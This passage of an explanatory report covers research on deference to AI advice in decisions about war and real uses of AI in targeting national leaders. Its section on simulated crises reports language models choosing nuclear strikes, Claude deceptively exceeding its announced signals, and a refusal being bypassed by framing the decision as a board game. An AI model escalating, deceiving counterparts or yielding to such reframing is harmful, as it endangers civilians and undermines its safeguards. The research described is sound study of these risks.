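Overall, people changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with people's AI background, which Horowitz and Kahn scored by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answer 20% of the time, those with somewhat higher scores 25%, and those with the highest scores 16%. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

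Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people who got them all right. Making the task harder raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points. The description of the testing clearly affected mainly people who already trusted AI more than average.

These figures measure reliance, not bias, because the advice was right about half the time and many of the people who changed their answer were correcting a mistake. People who had done badly during practice used the advice better if they knew more about AI. Their accuracy when the advice mattered rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

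The fall to 16% is also less certain than the rise before it, because few people had high scores. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The survey dates from 2022, when hardly anyone had used a chatbot based on a large language model. If the curve still holds, the spread of chatbots since then may have moved many people from the sceptical end to the middle, where reliance is highest. Officials who have spent a year drafting emails with a chatbot could be among them.

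### Are future officers different?

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice less often than the civilians. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation in 20 of 516 cases (3.9%), compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age,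 sex and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, may explain the difference, but they admit that they cannot prove it. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The cadets also took the test three years later and got 77% of practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but not for whatever young people in general learned about AI between 2022 and 2025. A fairer test would give the survey to cadets and other students in the same month, or to cadets before and after a course on AI.

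The finding on algorithm aversion needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of cases and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But only about half of the advice was correct, so these figures would mean that both groups rejected roughly nine out of ten correct pieces of advice. More likely, many participants already had the right answer and had nothing to change. The researchers write that they counted only the cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals are about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round with AI advice. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in a first answer.

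Cadets deferred to AI about as much as to people, changing their answer 6.5% of the time after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst, a difference small enough to be chance. They were influenced more by how well tested the adviser was, switching 8.5% of the time when the survey described it as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was still being tested. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

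Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the "tested" advisers were wrong just as often as the others, so the label carried no information. The result could equally be a warning about procurement. If officers trust a system more when told it was thoroughly tested, a contractor or ministry that gives this assurance too easily can produce deference even among well-trained people.

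Neither study tested errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer first and could change it only if they received advice. Committing to an answer first probably also made them less deferential. In practice, an official may read the software's assessment at the start of a briefing, before forming a view.

Horowitz and Kahn chose the aircraft task partly because junior personnel do this kind of work, not people in the White House. Their results therefore apply best to the most junior people whose work feeds into a decision on war, and are much weaker evidence of how a leader would treat a machine's recommendation to attack.

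### What senior officers say they would trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of more experienced people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Most of the officers were between 36 and 55 years old. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), an earlier commentary on the same survey, reports nearly 100 usable responses, containing more than 800 ratings in total. The officers were a convenience sample, recruited because they were available, and do not represent the Army or Navy as a whole.

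The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which researchers describe something by several attributes, vary all of them at random, and use people's ratings to work out how much each attribute matters. Every officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI, which varied in nine attributes. They rated their trust in each version from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"), and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

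| Attribute | What varied | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | moderate, substantial or maximum | 0.59, 0.62 and 0.70 |
| Autonomy | manual, mixed or full | 0.68 for mixed, 0.59 for full |
| Purpose | strikes or non-lethal tasks | 0.68 for collecting intelligence, 0.66 for protection |
| Civilian casualties | from 0–2 upwards | 0.47 at the highest level |
| Soldiers saved | from 0–2 upwards | 0.58 at the lowest level |
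| Contribution to the mission | low, medium or high | 0.67 for high |
| Regulation | none, American or international | 0.66 for American, 0.67 for international |
| Platform | ground, air or space | no clear effect |
| Other countries using it | rivals, allies or partners | no clear effect |

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect on officers' trust. Trust was 0.31 lower at the highest level of casualties than at the lowest, a change about three times as large as the increase from moderate to maximum precision. Officers did not trust a technology more when China or Russia also had it, which is surprising because governments often cite competition as a reason to adopt AI. Full autonomy reduced trust most when the technology was used for strikes.

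Lushenko emphasises the officers' scepticism, and their written comments support this. One promised never to fully trust AI, however good it became. But their ratings were more favourable. On average, even a technology with moderate precision or full autonomy scored slightly above 0.5, the midpoint between distrust and trust. Only the table's average for the highest civilian casualties is below the midpoint.

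One officer wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems that no human controls. This would be a poor standard for a system that warns of war. In the earlier base-rate example, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% would reduce the share of warnings that are real from one in eleven to about one in fifty. Officers who are used to judging weapons by accuracy might trust such a system far more than they should.

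The survey's main limit is its scenario. It asked officers to imagine "a large war involving the United States" in which the Army adopts a new technology against an equal adversary. The war was already under way, so the officers did not have to decide whether to start one, and they received no advice that they could follow or reject. The experiment therefore measures stated trust in a military technology, not deference to advice about going to war. Stated trust may not predict behavior, since a general who gives an AI system a low rating in a survey might still accept its assessment in practice, and one who rates it highly might have staff check every line.

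Lushenko thinks officers probably use similar criteria at every level, from the battlefield to the war room, and encourages researchers to test this with scenarios about deterrence or ending a war. Until someone does, the survey is better evidence about which weapons officers would accept than about how they would advise a president. Lushenko also notes that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

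In November 2023 Lushenko extended the survey to nearly 500 cadets training at universities across the United States. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and accepted lower accuracy, particularly when the technology would contribute most to the mission. These results are compatible with those from West Point, where the study compared cadets with civilians and measured what they did. The cadets' answers suggest that deference could increase as a generation more comfortable with AI moves up the ranks.

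### Could reliance on AI weaken moral judgement?

All of these experiments tested people in a single sitting, so they cannot detect the deskilling that Erskine fears from long reliance on software. Pilots who rarely fly by hand face a similar problem, but they can practise in a simulator and see the results of their mistakes immediately.

Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, considers the loss of skill a real concern but not the deepest one. The paper starts from the Just War tradition, a body of moral thought about when states may fight and how. One principle of this tradition is that a state should go to war only if it has a reasonable prospect of success. A newer one discourages limited strikes that are likely to escalate. Both seem well suited to AI because they depend on probabilities.

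Renic accepts that people have a dismal record on these questions. Leaders have started hopeless wars out of revenge, fear and frustration, and in 2022 many Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to fall quickly. A computer would not act out of revenge, but someone has to define success before it can estimate the chance of achieving it. For Ukraine, success could mean recovering Crimea, recovering only the territory lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. The estimate would be very different for each goal, and choosing among the goals is a moral and political decision.

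Renic fears that leaders who are used to receiving percentages will stop asking such questions and lose a "tragic sensibility", an awareness that foresight is limited, that uncertainty never goes away and that ambition in war is dangerous. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the enemy body count and neglected the country's history and culture. Software would have correctly predicted that NATO would defeat Muammar Gaddafi's forces in Libya in 2011, but it might have encouraged leaders to think even less about the collapse of the state that followed.

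None of these examples involved AI. Officials reduced a war to numbers without it, so the danger is real, but the examples don't show that AI makes it worse. Renic's argument also applies better to software that produces a probability than to a language model. An adviser who asks a language model what might happen to Libya after Gaddafi falls may get a list of dangers that nobody in the room had raised, though advisers may not ask.

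Renic also expects AI to encourage action bias, a preference for acting over doing nothing. Goalkeepers show this bias when they dive for a penalty even though they might do better to stand still. As a warning, Renic cites a report that Israeli personnel often spent only 20 seconds on each target marked by the Lavender system. Kahn and colleagues think the report was probably wrong and the system reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the case shows people following rules set by their superiors more than deferring to a machine.

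Vold deliberately argues the other side, but stresses that identifying benefits does not mean recommending that governments use AI. Senior commanders advise political leaders on what force could achieve, and interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and staff officers found that they rely on judgement, discretion and intuition. Vold thinks AI could support their intuition in three ways.

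AI could help commanders narrow their options. When time is short, US Army guidance allows a commander to have staff develop only one course of action, usually chosen by intuition. Software could compare many more, taking account of terrain, weather, forces and civilians, and give the commander a ranked list. AI could also help with mental models, the simplified pictures people use to reason about a situation, for instance by drawing diagrams of how a manoeuvre might unfold. A wearable device that tracks sleep and heart rate might also warn commanders and advisers when they are too tired to make a good decision. President Bush's advisers, for example, met in the Situation Room on 12 September 2001 after very little sleep.

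The last suggestion is the safest, because a false warning would lead to little more than unnecessary rest, although the data would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Narrowing the options is riskier. If the software leaves out a diplomatic proposal or ranks it low, a tired commander may never consider it. This error of omission would be most likely under time pressure, which is also what makes a short list attractive.

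Renic and Vold could both be right, since AI might improve the decisions that leaders make this year while weakening their ability to make decisions without it ten years from now. To support Renic's claim, researchers would have to follow people over time. They could randomly assign officers to plan with or without AI for several months, then give both groups a new crisis to handle without AI. If Renic is right, the officers who had used AI should ask fewer questions than the others about the purpose of the war, the civilians at risk and the peace that would follow.

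Testing Vold's claim would require a wargame in which some tired commanders had AI support and others did not, and the judges did not know who had it. The organisers would also have to plant errors in the advice and leave out good options, because a test with only good advice would make deference look harmless. Since there is no agreed way to score a decision to go to war, the judges could score whether the commanders found the errors and thought of the missing options. Neither Renic nor Vold offers results of this kind.

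### Experts in the loop

Jenny Davis, the sociologist who wants a ban on automating resort-to-force decisions, proposes that governments keep "experts in the loop" when they use AI in these decisions. A human in the loop can be anyone with the authority to approve an action, but Davis wants people with deep knowledge of the matter at hand, and argues that AI makes their expertise more important. In the Vietnam example, the expert would be someone who knew the country well enough to say that the body count was the wrong measure.

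The aircraft experiments give this idea some support. People who were better at the task were less likely to change their answer on a machine's advice, and the cadets, who were better at it than the civilians, were misled less often. But people can learn to identify aircraft in five rounds with feedback. Vold notes that good intuition takes long practice where it is safe to fail, and few officials take part in more than one or two decisions to start a war. A government can find experts on Iran's politics or missile forces much more easily than experts on whether to attack Iran.

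Experts can also be too confident. People who knew the subject forecast a quick Russian victory in 2022, and self-confidence is one reason people reject good advice. An expert who dismisses every warning from a machine would be no better than a novice who accepts them all. Governments could test for both problems during exercises by adding known errors and correct but implausible-looking findings to the software's reports, then recording how often their experts catch the errors and accept the correct findings.

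Seeing the machine's assessment first may also shape what an expert looks for. Asking experts to write down their own view beforehand, as participants in the aircraft experiments had to do, would at least show when they had changed their minds and let a leader ask why. Nobody has yet tested whether this reduces deference in decisions about war. A simple test would be a wargame in which half the teams see the software's assessment first and the other half see it last.

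## What do language models choose when they play a leader in a crisis?

The danger of deferring to a language model depends on what the model recommends. Researchers have no public case to study, so they put models in invented crises and record their choices. The results are mixed and depend a great deal on how researchers design the crisis, although headlines suggest that AI almost always chooses to use nuclear weapons.

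### How a simulated crisis works

A researcher writes a scenario, such as a dispute over mineral deposits, and gives a model a role, such as president of one of the countries, and a menu of actions, which may range from talks to nuclear attack. The model picks from the menu and usually explains why. If the game has several turns, software works out the consequences and describes the new situation, and the model chooses again. Researchers typically score each action by severity to measure escalation.

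Rivera and colleagues ran an influential early crisis simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight AI agents, each playing a different country, chose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Elbaum and Panter, who later reran part of the experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), report that all five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in no predictable pattern. GPT-4-Base, the only model not refined with human feedback, escalated most.

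In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Both earlier studies used models that are now several generations old.

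### Two AI leaders in a nuclear crisis

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes the experiment behind most of the headlines, a February 2026 tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, the models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

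On every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and an action. A model could announce restraint and still attack. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranked from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Each action had a number that the models could not see. The side with the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two numbers, and a large enough lead won the game.

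Payne distinguishes four nuclear levels. The "all games" column counts games in which either side reached the level. The other columns show how often each model reached it in its 14 games.

| Level | Example | All games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125 and above) | announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
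| Tactical use (450 and above) | a nuclear strike on a military target | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Strategic threat (850 and above) | targeting major cities and demanding surrender | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war (1,000) | attacking the capital and population centres | 14% | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against the other models. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built trust, but at higher levels it usually did more than it had announced. It often threatened cities but never attacked them. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says he was surprised by how easily the models grasped the potential of deception.

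Gemini was the least predictable model, and its actions matched its signals only half the time. It was also the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, which it did on the fourth turn of a scenario that included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack.

Eight of the 30 available steps involved giving ground, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest step they chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, a figure that includes mere signals. After moves at the tactical level or above, the rate was 18% by one of Payne's counts and 14% by another.

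### What a deadline did to GPT-5.2

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a general 40-turn limit, and GPT-5.2 was cautious in them. Its median peak was 175, the step at which a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it crossed the tactical threshold in only one of six games. It lost all four of its games against other models, which learned that they could escalate without much response.

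The other twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew about. Half ended well before the deadline because one side had won. GPT-5.2's median peak rose to 900, and it crossed the tactical threshold in all eight of its games and won six. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes close to the deadline. It described them as limited to military targets.

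Payne suspects that training with human feedback gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than a prohibition, and that the prospect of certain defeat made it cross that threshold. If so, a ministry that tested the model only in slow crises would badly misjudge how it behaves in a fast one.

But the deadline may not fully explain the escalation. The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers, while those with deadlines included one in which the model's regime faced destruction and another in which the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A cautious model might escalate in those scenarios even with unlimited turns. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a simple way to settle the question.

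### What happened in 95% of the games?

In the study, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and at least one side crossed the tactical threshold in 95%. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), uses the figure for both results. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* uses it for launching strikes in one sentence and for signalling in another, and attributes Gemini's rate of tactical use to GPT-5.2. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports that no model chose all-out war voluntarily, but in the study Gemini did so once.

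Even the figure for tactical use may be too high, because two of the steps above 450 are threats against cities. A model that made such a threat without firing anything would apparently still count as having used a tactical weapon.

The game also included accidents, meant to represent the fog of war. Once a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would replace it with one up to three steps more severe. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents could only make things worse and that they happened in 18 of the 21 games. They also caused two of the three all-out attacks. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but it chose 725 in one case and 950 in the other, and the software raised both to 1,000. Payne discloses this, but the 14% in the table still includes both attacks.

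Counting by game also makes fairly rare choices look common. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 choices between them. If each choice had an independent 9% chance of being a nuclear strike, the share of games with at least one strike would be

1 − 0.91³² ≈ 95%.

According to the critique, even the most aggressive model chose tactical nuclear use or something more severe in at most 11% of its actions. That is much less often than the headlines imply, but still far more often than real states, none of which has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

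### Asking for one recommendation at a time

Jensen and colleagues took a different approach in August 2026. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI, which sells AI to the American military. In their benchmark, the model reads a description of a situation and picks the course of action a state should take. There is no opponent and there are no turns.

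Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation, and the rest concern arms control, stopping other states' nuclear programmes, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Varying the country and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the options were to avoid escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear force. The scenarios have no correct answers. The main score is the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear force.

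That share ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude never did. Yet Gemini also recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers.

Models that showed restraint in one area did not always show it in others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. When asked whether a state should build nuclear weapons, all eight models advised against it at least 99% of the time.

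For anyone seeking advice, the most worrying result is that the models often gave inconsistent answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers all agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and DeepSeek did this on 42%. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

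The models' choices also varied with the country they advised. They chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account. Stating that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but had no clear effect on the other five models.

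### How much can a prompt change?

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that wording affects what models choose. Nine models advised a country called Alpha on the last round of a contest over a fictional resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. According to the prompt, the model's leaders expected it to win. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Each model faced each version of the crisis 30 times in each of four languages.

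Five models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of the prompt's language. Others were more hesitant, and their launch rates varied with the language. When Alpha was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched 40% of the time in English and never in Japanese, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 53% in English to 13% in Japanese. Claude often mentioned the moral consequences of a strike when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests this may reflect how Japanese texts discuss nuclear weapons, though nobody outside the companies can check this against the training data.

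A follow-up test shows that factors other than language also matter. Touchent kept the prompt in English but added an instruction that most officials would consider harmless, telling Claude Sonnet that it must write out all of its analysis in English. The rate of nuclear launches rose from 40% to 93%. When the instruction specified Japanese instead, the rate was 37%, about the same as with no instruction.

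Prompts can also make a model more restrained. Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. When they had it write strategies for de-escalation before each move, its average escalation score fell 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Nuclear attacks, already rare, disappeared. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, cut the score by up to 48%. A 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

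Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment is too narrow to support that, because it used one model and one starting scenario and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. The calmer agents may have given in more often. The experiment does show that some of the escalation in earlier games came from careless prompting, which is easy to fix. But if 50 words can make a model more peaceful, an official who wants a war can probably make it more aggressive with an equally short prompt.

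GPT-5.2 appeared in three of these experiments. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and was cautious or ruthless in Payne's games depending on the scenario. It therefore makes little sense to call GPT-5.2 aggressive or cautious without describing the situation and the instructions.

### Are people more restrained?

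Payne's games and the benchmark had no human players, so neither can show that people would have done better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with groups of American MBA students given the same briefings and options. The crises concerned the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire, and none was about nuclear war.

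In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. In the second round this fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about what random guessing would achieve, since each decision had three to six options. The result is hard to interpret because only one group of students played each role, and two groups of students might have disagreed with each other just as much.

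Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models explained their choices mainly in terms of cooperation, stability and reducing risk. A leader who judged a recommendation by its tone could easily miss that the recommended action had become more severe.

Comparisons between models and people also depend on which people play. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes nuclear wargames at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s in which the mathematicians were quick to launch and the social scientists held back. A model that looks reckless compared with the social scientists might look ordinary compared with the mathematicians.

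Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to calling these experiments wargames. They argue that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure, and that a game between two models produces data only about models. They are not surprised that models escalate. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and states publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. Private doubts and quiet compromises appear less often in the training data.

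This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it. It would help explain why Payne's models never conceded anything, but not why the benchmark's models, which presumably learned from much the same books, almost never recommended nuclear use.

Payne largely accepts that the games are about machines, and calls the subject "machine psychology". Payne thinks it is worth studying because models are starting to support human strategists, even if nobody is about to give them nuclear codes. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, is more optimistic and suggests that AI could help leaders see where escalation tends to run out of control. That would work only if the simulated leaders behaved enough like real ones, and Solopova's results give little reason to assume that they do.

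### From the game to the briefing room

The rules of a game can make escalation the sensible choice. In Payne's tournament the more severe action gained territory, and in Touchent's game a launch won with no penalty. Neither game counted dead civilians, lost allies or a ruined economy against the winner, so a model that escalated was to some extent playing well. Payne considers the related objection that the Cold War setting primed the models, and replies that they behaved very differently from one another in the same setting. The rules could still have made all of them more likely to escalate.

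The benchmark also had no option to consult allies, send a private message or ask for more information, which are often the best things to do in a crisis. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of their answers on escalation and 39% of those on other subjects. In these answers, they tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Human reviewers could match most of these proposals to an option on the original list, so the menu did not badly distort the results, but it left out conditions that a leader would need to know.

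Models that play each other can also escalate in response to each other. In Payne's games, a model that answered nuclear threats with more threats faced an opponent that did the same, and there was no human on either side to pause or telephone. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from NSI, a national security institute at George Mason University, describes a more realistic setup in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior officers made the alliance's decisions while ChatGPT played Russia.

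Advising a leader is a different task from playing one. An adviser can present several options and admit uncertainty, and the leader can ask questions or ignore the advice. Touchent's models were advisers, and many of them still launched almost every time. None of these studies gave a model the same crisis in both roles, so the effect of the role is unknown.

Several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when Touchent asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. To get an answer, Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game. The game framing weakens the experiment, because a model may treat a game less seriously than a real war. It also shows how easily a user could get around the refusal.

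These experiments can guide how governments test models, but they cannot show how likely AI is to advise a real president to attack. Before using a model in a crisis, a government could ask it the same question many times, varying the wording, the language, the deadline and the order of the options, and letting the model propose options of its own. If its recommendation changed from waiting to striking, officials would know not to rely on any single answer. They would still need to test the model together with the people who will use it, because a leader who tends to defer to a machine may act on the one answer in five that recommends force.

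## How has AI been used to find and strike national leaders?

In the real operations that journalists have described, AI helped intelligence officers find people and prepare strikes, a more limited role than in the experiments with invented crises, where models acted as leaders and advisers. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and on 28 February, Israeli missiles killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at the start of a war. Most of what the public knows about AI's part in either operation comes from officials who spoke anonymously, often about their own agencies' successes.

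### Why finding a leader is an information problem

An air force with long-range missiles can destroy almost any building above ground. The hard part is knowing which building a leader will be in, and when. Leaders who fear an attack change their plans, avoid phones and may sleep in bunkers. But they can't work alone, and their guards, drivers and aides have shifts and habits. Intelligence agencies call a record of these habits a "pattern of life".

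*Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a Financial Times article published in the Irish Times, describes how Israel gathered intelligence in Tehran. Israel had hacked nearly all the city's traffic cameras years earlier, and algorithms added details to its files on the guards of senior officials. The cameras were one of hundreds of sources. Israel also used social network analysis, a mathematical method that examines the links between members of a group to find influential people, including those whose titles don't show their importance.

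Intelligence agencies can collect far more data than their analysts have time to review. In 2022 the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. An agency may therefore have a message that reveals a meeting but not find it until after the meeting. Software can search the material first and pass on the small part that seems relevant. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist who served in Israeli military intelligence, said AI let Israel use data that it had always been able to get but could never process.

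Speed is valuable because information about a leader's location goes out of date within hours or minutes. But software can only analyze information that has been collected, and a pattern of life, which describes what people usually do, is least reliable when they have just had a reason to change their habits.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began a 12-day war on 13 June 2025 by killing many of Iran's top generals and nuclear scientists. An intelligence officer who helped choose the targets said AI had helped Israelis sift quickly through large amounts of data, according to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones* (2025), an Associated Press report. The officer's task was to list generals and where they worked and spent their free time. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also relied on spies to identify scientists and members of the Revolutionary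 Guard, which controls Iran's ballistic missiles.

The officer said Israel's military began preparing targets with AI in October 2024, a month before Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claims to have ordered plans for the attack. Armies often prepare for wars that never happen, so the dates do not show that the target list influenced Netanyahu.

Even basic details of these strikes remain uncertain, and the most impressive accounts of precision are among the hardest to check. *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, a Washington Post article in the Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Israel redirected missiles in flight as their targets moved. It gives the example of Amir Ali Hajizadeh, commander of the Guard's aerospace force, whom Israel tracked from an office to a nearby apartment. The Associated Press reports that the head of the Guard's missile programme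 died in an underground bunker with at least seven others. Hajizadeh held that post, so at least one account is wrong or incomplete.

Khamenei survived the war, and officials have given different reasons. Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, said there had been no opportunity to kill him because he had probably gone underground and stopped communicating. American officials said at the time that President Trump had vetoed an Israeli plan to kill him (Fortune, 2025). Israeli officials later told the Post that they had raised the idea before the war but set it aside because the two governments had agreed to concentrate on Iran's nuclear programme. If Katz is right, better intelligence might have led to a strike, but if the other officials are right, the obstacle was political and better AI would not have removed it.

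### The strike on Khamenei

By early 2026, Israeli officers and US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, had drawn up a joint war plan that gave Israel the job of killing Iran's leaders. The plan's opening barrage included a strike on Khamenei and his closest advisers, whom the Israelis called the Group of Five.

The political discussions had also gone on for months. In December, Trump and Netanyahu agreed that an attack would be justified if Iran continued work on its nuclear programme, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Free Russia Forum's *NYT and WSJ* (2026). They met again on 11 February for nearly three hours. Netanyahu presented new intelligence on Iran's military capabilities, and the two discussed what to do if negotiations with Iran failed, according to the CNN report *Hacked traffic cameras and US intelligence* (Shalev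 and Diamond, 2026). Another round of negotiations was due the week after the strike.

Israeli intelligence had followed the Group of Five's almost weekly meetings for much of the previous year. It expected one on the evening of Saturday 28 February, but the two governments learned that it would be in the morning and brought the attack forward. Trump gave the order at 3.38 pm on Friday in Washington, just after midnight in Tehran. The missiles hit the compound at about 9.40 that morning, about nine and a half hours after the order, according to *How CIA intelligence enabled the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader* (2026), a New York Times article in The Irish Times.

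Officials disagree about who discovered the change. The New York Times account credits the CIA, which had tracked Khamenei for months and passed what it knew to Israel. In The New Arab's *Israel, US launched strikes as Iranian leader met with inner circle*, Reuters' sources credit Israeli intelligence. The Financial Times describes a joint effort, in which Israel's cameras and phone intercepts showed officials heading to the meeting while the Americans had "something even more concrete", a human source. All three accounts may be partly true, but officials like to credit their own agencies and have good reason to mislead the public about how they knew, since the source may still be in Iran.

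### AI, spies and mistakes by the targets

Israeli officials told the Post that a new, classified AI platform searched the data taken from Iran for clues to its leaders' lives and movements. They called it one of the most consequential advances in espionage of the past decade. Shalev and Diamond report that an Israeli source described an AI-powered "target production machine" that combined images, intercepted communications and agents' reports to produce precise locations. People had to validate its recommendations. A second source said Israel had used the same capabilities in June 2025. The reports do not establish whether the platform and the "machine" are the same system, what kind of AI they use or how often they are wrong.

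The officials also gave people a lot of credit. Israel had recruited insiders in the Iranian regime, and its hackers had spent years breaking into cameras, payment systems and security databases. For a target as important as Khamenei, Israeli military doctrine requires two senior officers, working independently, to confirm where the target is and who is with them. If the military followed this doctrine, officers rather than software made the final judgment about Khamenei's location.

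The targets' own mistakes may have mattered most. Khamenei had two bunkers, and one person interviewed by the Financial Times said Israel's bombs could not have reached him in either. He stayed above ground in central Tehran, with a huge American force nearby, eight months after Israel had killed many of his generals in a surprise attack. "Nobody can explain it," a senior Israeli security official told the Post. Iran had restricted its guards' use of mobile phones, but the guards checked them after their shifts.

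This evidence does not show how much difference AI made. Without it, Israel might not have understood the routines around Khamenei well enough to recognise an opportunity, or the human source might have been enough. A fair test would compare what officers found using the platform with what they would have found without it, and only the agencies could run one.

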